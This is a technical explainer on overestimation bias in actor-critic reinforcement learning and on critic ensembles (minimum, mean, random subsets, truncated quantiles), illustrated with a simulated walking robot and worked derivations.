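# Critic ensembles as a defence against the exploitation of value errors in actor-critic reinforcement learning

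## Actors, critics and three kinds of adversary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Actor-critic methods divide this work between two neural networks. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and training adjusts the actor to choose actions with higher estimates. Because the critic is itself a learned approximation, some of its estimates are wrong, and training also pushes the actor towards actions whose reward the critic overestimates. A common defence is to train several critics, a critic ensemble, and combine their outputs into one estimate, usually a cautious one. How much this protects an agent depends on what is searching for the errors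 and whether it searches while the agent is still learning.

### A walking robot

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test environment, simulates a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds the agent receives 17 numbers describing the robot's state: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, the matching velocities, and the forward speed. The agent then chooses six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint, and the simulator returns a reward and the next state. The reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for applying torque. The episode ends if the torso's height leaves the range of 0.8 to 2 metres or the torso tilts by more than one radian. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

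A single reward is a poor guide to good walking, since a lunge can earn a high speed for a few steps and finish in a fall. The agent therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$R_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, often 0.99. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. A robot walking steadily at two metres per second collects a reward of about 3 per step, so its Q-value is close to 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, ignoring the time limit.

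The critic is a network that takes the 17 state numbers and the six torques as input and outputs one number, its estimate of the Q-value. It learns from the replay buffer, which stores past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. As *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, each transition can be used for many updates, so the agent needs less new experience. This matters a good deal with a real robot, because falls cost money.

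The buffer holds rewards, however, and not the returns that the current policy would earn. Actor-critic methods fill the gap by bootstrapping. The value of acting now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of acting next, so the critic learns from the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the actor would take there, and the last term is a critic's own estimate. Errors travel along this route. Suppose the true value is 300 but the estimate for the next state is 310. The target becomes 3 + 0.99 × 310 = 309.9, and an error of almost ten moves back one step, to the state before. To keep the target from lurching about, most algorithms compute it with a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights follow the original slowly (moving, say, 0.5% of the way at each update).

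In a game with four possible moves, an agent could score each move with the critic and take the best. An agent that sets six continuous torques cannot score every possible action, and OpenAI's tutorial page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* points out that running an optimisation over actions at every time step would be unacceptably slow. The actor replaces that optimisation by computing an action directly from the state. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimate. In algorithms of this family, reward affects the actor's update only through the critic.

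### The losses of soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the algorithm on which much of the later work on critic ensembles builds. Soft actor-critic (SAC) gives the agent a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration. It has one actor $\pi_\theta$ and two critics, $Q_{\phi_1}$ and $Q_{\phi_2}$. In the notation of another tutorial page, OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, each critic minimises

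$$L(\phi_i)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s',d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_{\phi_i}(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

with the target

$$y=r+\gamma(1-d)\Big(\min_{j=1,2}Q_{\bar\phi_j}(s',\tilde a')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a'\mid s')\Big),\qquad \tilde a'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s').$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over transitions drawn from the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$, $\phi_i$ are the weights of critic $i$, and $\bar\phi_j$ are the weights of target network $j$. The value of $d$ is 1 if the step ended the episode, as a fall does, and 0 otherwise, so a fallen robot has no future value. The tilde on $\tilde a'$ means that the action is freshly sampled from the current actor rather than taken from the buffer. The term $-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a'\mid s')$ is large when the actor gave that action a low probability, so on average it measures entropy, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward each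 unit of entropy is worth. Both critics learn from the same target $y$, which uses the smaller of the two target networks' estimates, a method called clipped double Q-learning. If those estimates for the next state are 290 and 310, the target is 290.1 (leaving entropy aside) instead of the 309.9 that the larger estimate would give.

The actor's parameters $\theta$ are chosen to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tilde a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\min_{j=1,2}Q_{\phi_j}(s,\tilde a)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)\Big].$$

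The actor's update uses states from the buffer and actions from the current actor, while the critics' weights stay fixed. To produce an action, the actor computes a mean and a spread, adds noise scaled by the spread to the mean, and squashes the result into the allowed range. With the noise held fixed, the action is a smooth function of the actor's weights $\theta$, so the chain rule converts the slope of the critics' estimate with respect to each torque into a change in those weights.

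The trouble arises because the critic loss corrects errors only at state-action pairs in the buffer, while the actor's objective uses the critics' estimates for whatever actions the actor now proposes, including some the robot has never tried. Once the robot tries one, the outcome enters the buffer and the estimate can be corrected, but until then nothing keeps it from being too high. Using two critics helps guard against this but is not strictly necessary. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, though two made learning markedly faster on the harder tasks.

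### Where an ensemble's output enters

A critic ensemble is a set of critics trained for the same policy, with an aggregation rule that turns their outputs into one estimate. SAC's pair of critics is the smallest possible ensemble. The critics in an ensemble usually share a replay buffer and often a target, and differ mainly in their random starting weights.

The combined estimate can be used in the critic's target, the actor's objective, or both. In the target, it limits the error that bootstrapping passes back from one state to another. In the actor's objective, it changes the function that the actor maximises. If the ensemble were used only in the actor's objective, each critic could still bootstrap from its own overestimates, and the ensemble would restrain the actor only through the direction of its policy updates.

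Published algorithms differ in how they combine critics for the target and for the actor. TD3, introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), uses the minimum of two critics in the target but trains the actor to maximise the first critic's estimate alone. SAC uses the minimum for both. REDQ, introduced in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), typically trains ten critics, uses the smaller estimate of a random two in the target, and trains the actor on the mean of all ten. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the algorithm learn separate degrees of caution for the target and the actor. The target quickly became conservative, while the actor's estimate stayed neutral or somewhat optimistic. So an agent with a "pessimistic ensemble" may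 have an actor that is not trained directly on pessimistic estimates.

### Three searchers

The most constant searcher is the actor's own optimisation. It has no intent. Gradient ascent moves toward higher estimates, and an estimate can be high because the action is good or because the critic is wrong; the gradient is the same in either case. In the walker's case the critic might overrate a violent forward lean that the buffer barely covers, and the actor's updates would then favour leaning. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces that action. They also measured the effect on an earlier version of this robot, with an older single-critic algorithm called DDPG. Its average estimate over 10,000 states lay clearly above the returns that its policy really earned. (Why errors that average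 zero should end up as overestimation takes a derivation of its own.)

A trained adversary is a second agent that the developers add on purpose. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) set this up as a zero-sum game in which the learner, or protagonist, maximises the discounted reward and the adversary minimises it. For the walker, the adversary might control a force that shoves the torso. A 2020 survey, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the adversary's job as finding the trajectories with the worst rewards, which give the protagonist hard examples to practise on. In *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both players are SAC agents with their own critics, and they take turns learning while the other's policy is held fixed.

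The adversary gains from errors in the protagonist's critic, even though its reward doesn't refer to them, because it pushes the protagonist into states where data are scarce or uninformative and the critic's estimates are bad. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an unconstrained adversary often gains by disrupting how the protagonist learns rather than by finding real weaknesses in its policy. In their simulated walking task, under standard adversarial training, the protagonist's states spread widely but leaned toward failure, with a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. The robot spent much of its practice time collapsing, which teaches little about walking. The adversary also has a critic, and its own actor can exploit that critic's errors.

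The third kind of adversary is an attacker, someone outside the training process who can tamper with what the agent receives. The attacker can falsify observations. If the torso angle is falsified, for example, the actor computes torques for a posture the robot is not in. The attacker can also alter rewards or states in the stored transitions, so that every critic trained on those records learns the same error. This second method creates critic errors rather than finding existing ones. A trained adversary may also perturb observations, but it differs from an attacker in that developers control it and can weaken, reschedule or disable it.

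### Training and deployment

The critic is usually not needed after training. When Haarnoja and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk, a workstation held and updated the networks, and the robot's on-board computer ran only the latest policy. After about two hours of practice on flat ground, the robot could walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs with no further learning. The team attributed this to entropy maximisation, not to the pair of critics, and the robot did not use the critics to choose its steps. *OASIS* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, likewise trains one actor with two critics and needs only the actor in deployment.

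The searchers therefore meet different defences depending on when they act.

| Searcher | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's own optimisation | Acts at every actor update | Stops when the updates stop |
| Trained adversary | Acts throughout, in alternation with the protagonist's learning | Acts only if testers set an adversary against the finished policy |
| Attacker on training data | Acts before or during learning | Changes nothing more, but the policy keeps what it learned from the false data |
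| Attacker on observations | Can act if the training sensors are within reach | Acts mainly here |

A critic ensemble works in the middle column. When a deployed walking robot receives a false sensor reading, the actor maps the reading to torques, and the system doesn't compute the critics' minimum or their disagreement. Any resistance the robot has must already be in the actor's weights.

A critic can substantially improve a policy that later runs without it. The clearest figure comes from a related technique, in which a single critic gets better information than the actor. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained a controller to cope with failed thrusters. Its simplest actor, which had no memory and no information about the faults, scored 4.8% in one of the fault tests. The same actor design scored 66.4% when only the critic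 received the true fault state during training. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial theoretical explanation: with exact values, giving the critic extra information about the state leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so the gains come from better value estimates in practice. An ensemble is a different way to improve those estimates, and neither result measures how large its effect would be.

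For attacks after deployment, what an agent experiences in training matters at least as much as the accuracy of its value estimates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) argues for adversarial training on the grounds that a protagonist that learns its task under destabilising disturbances keeps the skills that counter them. An ensemble can help keep such training stable, but it can't supply the disturbances. A walking agent that was never pushed or given false sensor readings in training has had little opportunity to learn a response, however accurate its critics were.

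Some systems keep using a critic after training. In *DexWAC* (2026), a model for robot hands, the actor proposes eight candidate action sequences, a critic with 644 million parameters scores them, and the robot executes the one with the highest Q-value. This continues the search against the critic, because picking the highest of eight imperfect scores favours candidates that the critic overrates, much as gradient ascent does. Replacing that critic with an ensemble could protect the deployed robot directly.

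## How a policy's search turns critic errors into overestimation

Even if a critic's errors average zero, its estimates for the actions a policy chooses can be too high, because training steers the policy towards actions with high estimates. Suppose two actions open to the walking robot are both worth 300, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 310 in three cases out of four and 290 only when both errors are negative, so it averages 305. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate, and uses that estimate as the action's value, therefore overestimates that value by 5 on average.

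The argument holds for any number of actions and any spread of errors. Write $\hat Q(a)$ for the estimate of action $a$, and let $a^*$ be the action whose estimate is highest on average. The maximum over all actions can never be lower than $\hat Q(a^*)$, so averaging over the errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \hat Q(a)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(a)\big].$$

When each estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action. The gap between the two sides is the maximisation bias, called the optimizer's curse in decision analysis.

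### The size of the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the gap for Q-learning, an older method that has no actor. Its target is $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, so it compares all the actions available in the next state and uses the highest estimate. They assumed $n$ actions of equal true value, with independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If the errors ran from 0 to 1 instead, the highest of $n$ would average $n/(n+1)$. Stretching that result to the real interval gives the expected excess:

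$$2\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{n+1}-\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With one action the excess is zero, with two it is 0.33ε, and with ten it is 0.82ε. The target is then too high by γ times the excess.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal values. If the best action's value exceeds the next best action's by more than 2ε, its estimate is always the highest and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements lead to places of similar merit, and a smaller one in games, where few moves are good. Robot walking is probably similar to navigation, since a slightly different knee torque rarely changes the return much.

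Real errors are neither uniform nor independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a version that needs neither condition. Suppose $m$ actions have the same true value, their errors sum to zero, and the mean squared error is $C>0$. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With two actions and $C=100$, for example, the errors must be +10 and −10, so the excess is 10. This minimum shrinks as actions are added because it describes the most favourable case, in which one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high. With independent random errors, the excess grows with the number of actions.

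They also showed that the bias doesn't depend on noise in the data. They fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states, leaving out different states for each of ten actions. The curves deviated from the true values between the samples, and the highest of the ten was too high almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but deviated further elsewhere and overestimated more. A neural critic is also a flexible function, so it can still overestimate when it fits the replay buffer closely.

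### Gradient ascent instead of a maximum

Training moves the actor's actions up the slope of the critic's estimate, without computing a maximum over actions. Suppose that in some state the return does not depend on the ankle torque, and the critic is right at the current torque, but an error gives its estimate a slope of 20 per unit of torque. An update that moves the torque 0.1 uphill raises the estimate by 2 and leaves the return unchanged, so the estimate is now 2 too high. If the error sloped the other way, the actor would move the torque in that direction instead, and the estimate would still end up 2 too high.

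Fujimoto and colleagues turned this intuition into a proof in the TD3 paper, for deterministic actors such as those of DDPG and TD3. Start from the current policy $\pi$ and imagine two small updates of equal size. One follows the gradient of the critic $Q_\phi$ and produces the policy $\pi_{c}$. The other follows the gradient of the true value $Q^\pi$, which no real agent knows, and produces $\pi_{t}$. Averaged over states,

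$$\mathbb{E}\,Q_\phi(s,\pi_{c}(s))\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,Q_\phi(s,\pi_{t}(s))\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,Q^\pi(s,\pi_{t}(s))\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,Q^\pi(s,\pi_{c}(s)).$$

The first inequality holds because the critic's gradient is the direction in which its estimate rises fastest, so a small enough step in that direction raises the estimate at least as much as any other step of the same length. The last inequality holds for the same reason, applied to the true value and its gradient. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the actions of $\pi_{t}$. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic's estimate for the updated policy's actions is at least as high as their true value.

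The proof requires small steps and gradients scaled to equal length. Without the scaling, it requires the stricter condition that the critic is right on average for the current policy and for policies a short way along the true update. The proof doesn't cover a critic that is already too pessimistic, which is roughly what a cautious ensemble is designed to produce. It also doesn't establish how large the overestimation is. Fujimoto and colleagues concede that a single update may add very little, but they are concerned about the error that builds up over many updates.

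### Checking estimates against rollouts

Researchers have to measure the bias to tell whether it matters in practice, but the true Q-value of a walking robot's action is unknown, so they estimate it with rollouts. They start the simulator in a chosen state, take the action, follow the current policy from then on, and add up the discounted rewards. The critic's estimate minus this return is an estimate of the critic's bias. Because a single return depends partly on chance, they average over many rollouts or many states.

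The best-known measurement of overestimation in actor-critic methods is the 2018 comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which DDPG overestimated values on the walker. They took the true values from the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. They repeated the comparison throughout a million steps of training and found the same clear overestimation on a one-legged hopper. A second experiment on the hopper comes closer to isolating the cause. With the policy frozen, the critic's estimates stabilised similarly whether the target network updated quickly or slowly, but when the policy was learning too, a fast target network made the estimates diverge wildly. The divergence came from the actor and critic learning from each other, not from bootstrapping alone.

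Later algorithms use other safeguards, but overestimation persists. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Double DQN chooses the next action with its current network and scores that action with its target network. The target network is only a delayed copy of the current one, so the two are too alike for one to correct the other's errors.

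Rollouts can also mislead. If the simulator cuts off a steadily walking robot 100 steps after the starting state, the rollout misses about 37% of the return, and an accurate critic appears to overestimate. SAC's critics estimate reward and entropy bonus together, so a fair comparison has to include both in the rollout's return. Rollouts along the current policy's path test the critic only at actions that policy takes, so they don't detect an overrated action that the actor has not yet reached.

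### How bootstrapping multiplies a small error

A modest excess at each choice would do limited harm if it stayed where it arose. Bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, where the next choice adds to it. Suppose selection adds a constant bias $b$ to every next-state estimate, on top of any error $e$ already in the critic. After one round of updates the error is $\gamma(e+b)$. Starting from zero, it grows as $\gamma b$, then $\gamma b+\gamma^2 b$, and so on towards

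$$b\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k=\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, the error reaches about 9.5b after ten rounds and 63b after a hundred, and its limit is 99b. For a walking robot whose actions have true values of about 300, an excess of 1 per choice could eventually inflate the estimates by a third.

This is a bad case rather than a forecast, since it assumes the same excess in every state and an episode that never ends. The end of an episode cuts the chain: a fallen robot has no future value to overestimate, so states just before a fall inherit little error. Errors of mixed sign also partly cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the leftover errors of the individual updates. A consistent lean in those errors therefore adds up much faster than scatter does. (Estimates can also run away because the critic's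 own optimisation becomes unstable, a different failure with different remedies.)

Thrun and Schwartz saw the effect in a simulated robot that had five possible movements and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their best function approximator, learning failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98. With a weaker one, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. A high discount factor lets more error accumulate. It also shrinks the real difference in value between neighbouring states, so a smaller error can reverse their order. The 0.98 threshold is specific to that task and those approximators, and agents now routinely learn with 0.99.

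### Actions missing from the data

The formula ε(n−1)/(n+1) treats every action's error as equally large. A trained critic's errors are far larger for actions missing from the replay buffer. *For SALE* (2023) points out that the critic's estimates for these actions are effectively guesses.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose the critic correctly values a familiar action at 300. An unfamiliar action is really worth 280, but the error in its estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from -40 to 40. In a quarter of cases the estimate exceeds 300, and the agent prefers the unfamiliar action. The estimate then averages 310, which is 30 too high, and the agent loses 20 in real return. In the other three quarters the agent ignores the action and the error has no effect. The inflated estimate also enters the target for the previous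 state, so estimates rise even for actions that the data cover well, as *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Giving some transitions more weight in the loss does not solve this, because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes, no reweighting can reconstruct a state-action pair that is absent from the data.

An agent that interacts with its environment can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, but an agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed the difference by training two DDPG agents simultaneously on the hopper task. Only one agent acted, and both learned from a buffer of that agent's experience. The acting agent's value estimates were stable, while the other agent's diverged and it performed much worse in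 every trial.

Good data do not prevent overestimation. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained SAC on a fixed set of expert runs from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative returns while its Q-value estimates were positive and enormous, and adding more expert data did not close the gap. Expert data contain few bad actions, so they do little to correct a critic that overrates one.

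But overestimation only partly explains why learning from fixed data fails. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the side-by-side experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally failed to learn properly, but it strongly overestimated in only about 12 games. In a further test on four games, they computed the passive agent's targets entirely from the active agent's networks. The passive agent then no longer overestimated relative to the active one, yet it still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the problem starts with wrong extrapolation to rarely seen actions and that bootstrapping amplifies it. A method that only lowers inflated values may therefore leave much of the failure uncorrected.

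Online correction also has limits. The agent must have at least one bad experience to correct each error, which on a real robot can mean a fall, and it can correct errors only as fast as new experience arrives. Chen and colleagues ran SAC with 20 updates per environment step instead of the usual one. The critics' bias then varied widely between states and actions, its average fluctuated during training, and the agent did poorly on the hardest robots. The policy also avoids actions that the critics underestimate, so only deliberate exploration will reveal those errors.

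Fujimoto, Meger and Precup note that some overestimation can be useful in online learning, because it draws the agent towards actions it knows little about. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against relying on this, since maximisation bias appears only after updates and can inflate values that the agent has no reason to investigate. Unlike an exploration bonus, which is meant to favour actions with little data, maximisation bias favours any action whose value error happens to be positive.

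### Harmless and exploitable overestimation

A policy can exploit a critic's errors only if they differ between actions. Suppose action A is worth 300 and action B is worth 290. If the critic overestimates both by 50, the agent still picks A. An actor trained by gradient is also unaffected, because adding a constant to a function leaves its slope unchanged. If the critic is instead right about A but overestimates B by 15, the agent picks B and loses 10, even though the average error has fallen from 50 to 7.5.

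An error that is equal for every action in a state doesn't change which action looks best there, but in practice it rarely stays harmless. Suppose a critic overrates every action by 20 when the robot leans forward and by 5 when it stands upright. Bootstrapping turns this difference between states into a difference between actions one step earlier, where the target for an action that leads to leaning is overestimated by about 15 more than the target for one that leads to standing. Van Hasselt and colleagues regard this spread of wrong relative values as the way overestimation damages policies.

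The average bias that most studies report cannot distinguish the two kinds of error. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation of the bias across the state-action pairs that the policy visits, and argue that it matters just as much. They divide both figures by the size of the average return, so that results from early and late in training are comparable. A critic with a large average bias but a small spread is close to the constant case, while one with a small average and a large spread can still rank many actions in the wrong order. Even the spread is an imperfect guide, because the actor is affected by how errors differ between the actions available in the same state, and a rollout-based sample mostly compares different states.

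In Atari experiments, Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, the predecessor of Double DQN, overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. It still played Pong optimally, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell just as its estimates began to rise sharply. Changing only the target to that of Double DQN raised the median score across the games from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level, although results varied by game. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

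*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 60 variants of SAC on 14 continuous-control tasks with simulated robots, measuring bias with five rollouts per estimate. Agents that overestimated more tended to perform worse, although the strength of the link varied a good deal from task to task. This correlation does not establish that overestimation caused the poor performance, since a poor policy also makes accurate estimates harder to learn.

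Lowering the average bias as far as possible does not reliably produce better policies either. Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of Q-networks in which each network's target used the other's estimate of the chosen action's value. Pairs that shared their hidden layers still generally overestimated, and scored 31% above Double DQN overall. Fully separate pairs had much lower estimates, often below the true values, but scored only 23% above Double DQN.

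## Combining several critics: minimum, mean and uncertainty penalty

A second critic helps because its errors differ from those of the first, and the rule for combining their estimates affects both the size and the sign of the remaining error. In the earlier example of two actions worth 300, with errors of 10 in either direction, one critic's higher estimate was 5 too high on average. If an agent has two critics with independent errors and picks the action with the higher mean estimate, that mean is 3.75 too high on average. If it instead takes the lower of the two estimates for each action and picks the action for which this is highest, the chosen estimate is 1.25 too low on average.

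### Averaging

The simplest rule is the mean of $N$ critics:

$$\mu(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,a).$$

If the critics' errors are independent and equally large, averaging divides the typical error by $\sqrt N$, so ten critics cut it to about a third. But picking the highest of several averaged estimates still favours upward errors. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maxmin Q-learning* that averaging a finite number of critics never completely removes the overestimation.

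Averaging also makes the bias more even across states and actions. Chen and colleagues tested this with SAC at 20 updates per environment step, where using the minimum of two critics works badly on the hardest robots. Replacing the minimum with the average of a larger ensemble significantly improved performance on Ant, a four-legged robot, and on a simulated humanoid. The agent still learned more slowly than REDQ, which keeps a minimum in the target.

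### Clipped double Q-learning

Taking the minimum of two critics grew out of Double Q-learning, in which each of two value estimates supplies the other's target. Fujimoto and colleagues first built a direct actor-critic version with two actors and two critics. The first actor, $\pi_1$, maximises $Q_1$, so the first critic's target uses $Q_2$ to value that actor's next action. $Q_2$ is less likely to overestimate this value, because $\pi_1$ wasn't trained to maximise $Q_2$. This reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the two critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's outputs. In some states, $Q_2$ is even higher than $Q_1$.

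Their remedy was to cap $Q_2$ at $Q_1$, which is the same as taking the smaller of the two:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s',a').$$

To save computation, they then dropped the second actor and trained both critics on this one target. The target is the same as with a single critic if $Q_2$ is higher than $Q_1$, and lower if $Q_2$ is lower. The rule therefore can't cause more overestimation than the ordinary target, though it can cause underestimation.

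Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so does not reinforce the error. This holds for an error in one action, but the minimum also lowers the estimate of the best action, which the policy does choose, and bootstrapping passes that reduction back to earlier states.

### The minimum over more critics

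Lan and colleagues extended the idea to $N$ critics, for agents that choose from a list of actions. Their target is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i(s',a').$$

Each update picks one critic at random and trains it on its own sample from the buffer, which keeps the critics' errors nearly independent. For independent errors, the bias of this target has an exact formula. Suppose $n$ actions have the same true value and every critic's error on every action is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Measure how far an error lies below its ceiling of $\varepsilon$, as a fraction $y$ of the full range $2\varepsilon$. For one action, the lowest estimate lies within $y$ of the ceiling only if all $N$ errors do, which has probability $y^N$. The highest of the $n$ minima lies further down than $y$ only if every action fails this condition, which has probability $(1-y^N)^n$. Adding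 up these probabilities gives the average distance from the ceiling:

$$\int_0^1(1-y^N)^n\,dy=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{kN}{kN+1}.$$

Converting back to the original scale, the expected error of the chosen estimate is

$$\varepsilon\left[1-2\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{kN}{kN+1}\right].$$

With one critic, the product reduces to $1/(n+1)$, and the formula becomes Thrun and Schwartz's $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$. The table gives the result in units of $\varepsilon$, and the error in the target is $\gamma$ times that result.

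| Critics under the minimum | 2 actions | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 | +0.98 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 | +0.82 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 | +0.43 |
| 5 | −0.52 | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

Two critics almost cancel the bias when the agent compares two actions, but leave more than half of the bias when the agent compares ten. Offsetting the bias takes four critics for ten actions and seven or eight for a hundred. Searching over more actions finds larger errors, so more critics are needed, but only roughly three more for each tenfold increase in the number of actions. An ensemble sized for many actions is too pessimistic when there are few. With ten critics and two actions, for example, the estimate is 0.73ε too low.

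Taking the minimum over more critics also makes the estimate for each action less variable. If every critic is equally accurate, the variance falls from $\varepsilon^2/3$ with one critic to about $0.08\varepsilon^2$ with five. If the critics split a fixed amount of data, each one is noisier, and Lan and colleagues calculate that at least eight are then needed for the minimum to vary less than a single critic trained on all the data.

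Real critics have partly correlated errors, so the minimum is less pessimistic than in the table. An actor also searches less effectively than a maximum over a long list, because each update moves it only a small step from the current action.

### Random subsets

Under a plain minimum, adding critics makes the value estimates steadier but also lower. REDQ separates these effects by taking the minimum over a random subset of $M$ critics and training all $N$ critics on the resulting target. Chen and colleagues set $N=10$ and $M=2$, with an update ratio of 20, meaning 20 rounds of critic training for each step the robot takes. A high ratio lets the robot learn more from each real step.

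For independent errors with mean zero, the expected bias of the target provably depends on $M$, the number of critics sampled for the minimum, and not on $N$, the number in the ensemble. When $M=2$, for example, any two critics are statistically like any other two, so the minimum over a random pair has the same average whatever the size of the ensemble. With $M=1$ the bias is zero or positive, and it falls as $M$ grows until it becomes negative. $N$ can therefore be chosen solely to make the bias steadier. On Ant, increasing the ensemble from 2 to 15 critics generally made the average bias more stable and more even, and five critics already helped greatly.

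The experiments on subset size show how strong an actor's search is in practice. On Ant, $M=2$ gave a small, nearly constant underestimation and the best overall performance. Chen and colleagues also tried fractional values, such as $M=1.5$, where each update uses one or two critics with equal probability. When they took the minimum over an entire ensemble of more than three critics, the estimates became strongly negative and the critics unstable. In the table above, slight underestimation with two critics matches the column for two actions rather than the column for a hundred. The match is rough, since a critic can also underestimate because it lags behind an improving policy. Still, it suggests that the six torques of a walking robot do not require a minimum over many critics merely because they allow infinitely many actions. Agents that compute an exact maximum over a short list of actions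 can need more critics. In two of the video games that Lan and colleagues tested, a larger $N$ slowed early learning but gave better final scores.

Choosing the pair at random may itself help a little. Chen and colleagues tried replacing the random pair with the average over all possible pairs. This version did much worse on Ant but about as well on the three other robots.

### Truncated quantiles

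In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) object that the minimum allows only coarse adjustment, because the number of critics must be a whole number, and that it discards every estimate except the lowest. Their algorithm, TQC, uses critics that estimate the whole distribution of possible returns. Each critic outputs 25 numbers, called atoms, which approximate evenly spaced quantiles of that distribution, so the policy's return should fall below the lowest atom about 2% of the time and below the highest about 98% of the time.

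To form a target, TQC pools the atoms of five critics, sorts all 125 and drops the highest few, typically ten. Every critic learns to match the distribution formed by the remaining atoms. The number of dropped atoms doesn't depend on the number of critics, so users can adjust in small steps how much TQC lowers its estimates, and truncation works even with one critic. Truncation lowers the estimate more where returns vary more, even when the critics agree.

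The best number of atoms to drop per critic differed between robots. Kuznetsov and colleagues dropped five for Hopper, two for Walker, Ant and Humanoid, and none for HalfCheetah, which reduces the rule to ordinary averaging.

They also recorded which critics the dropped atoms came from. For any given state and action, one of the five critics supplied 35% of the dropped atoms on average and another only 9%. Over the whole buffer, however, each critic supplied almost exactly a fifth. No critic overestimated everywhere, so finding and removing the worst one would have been pointless.

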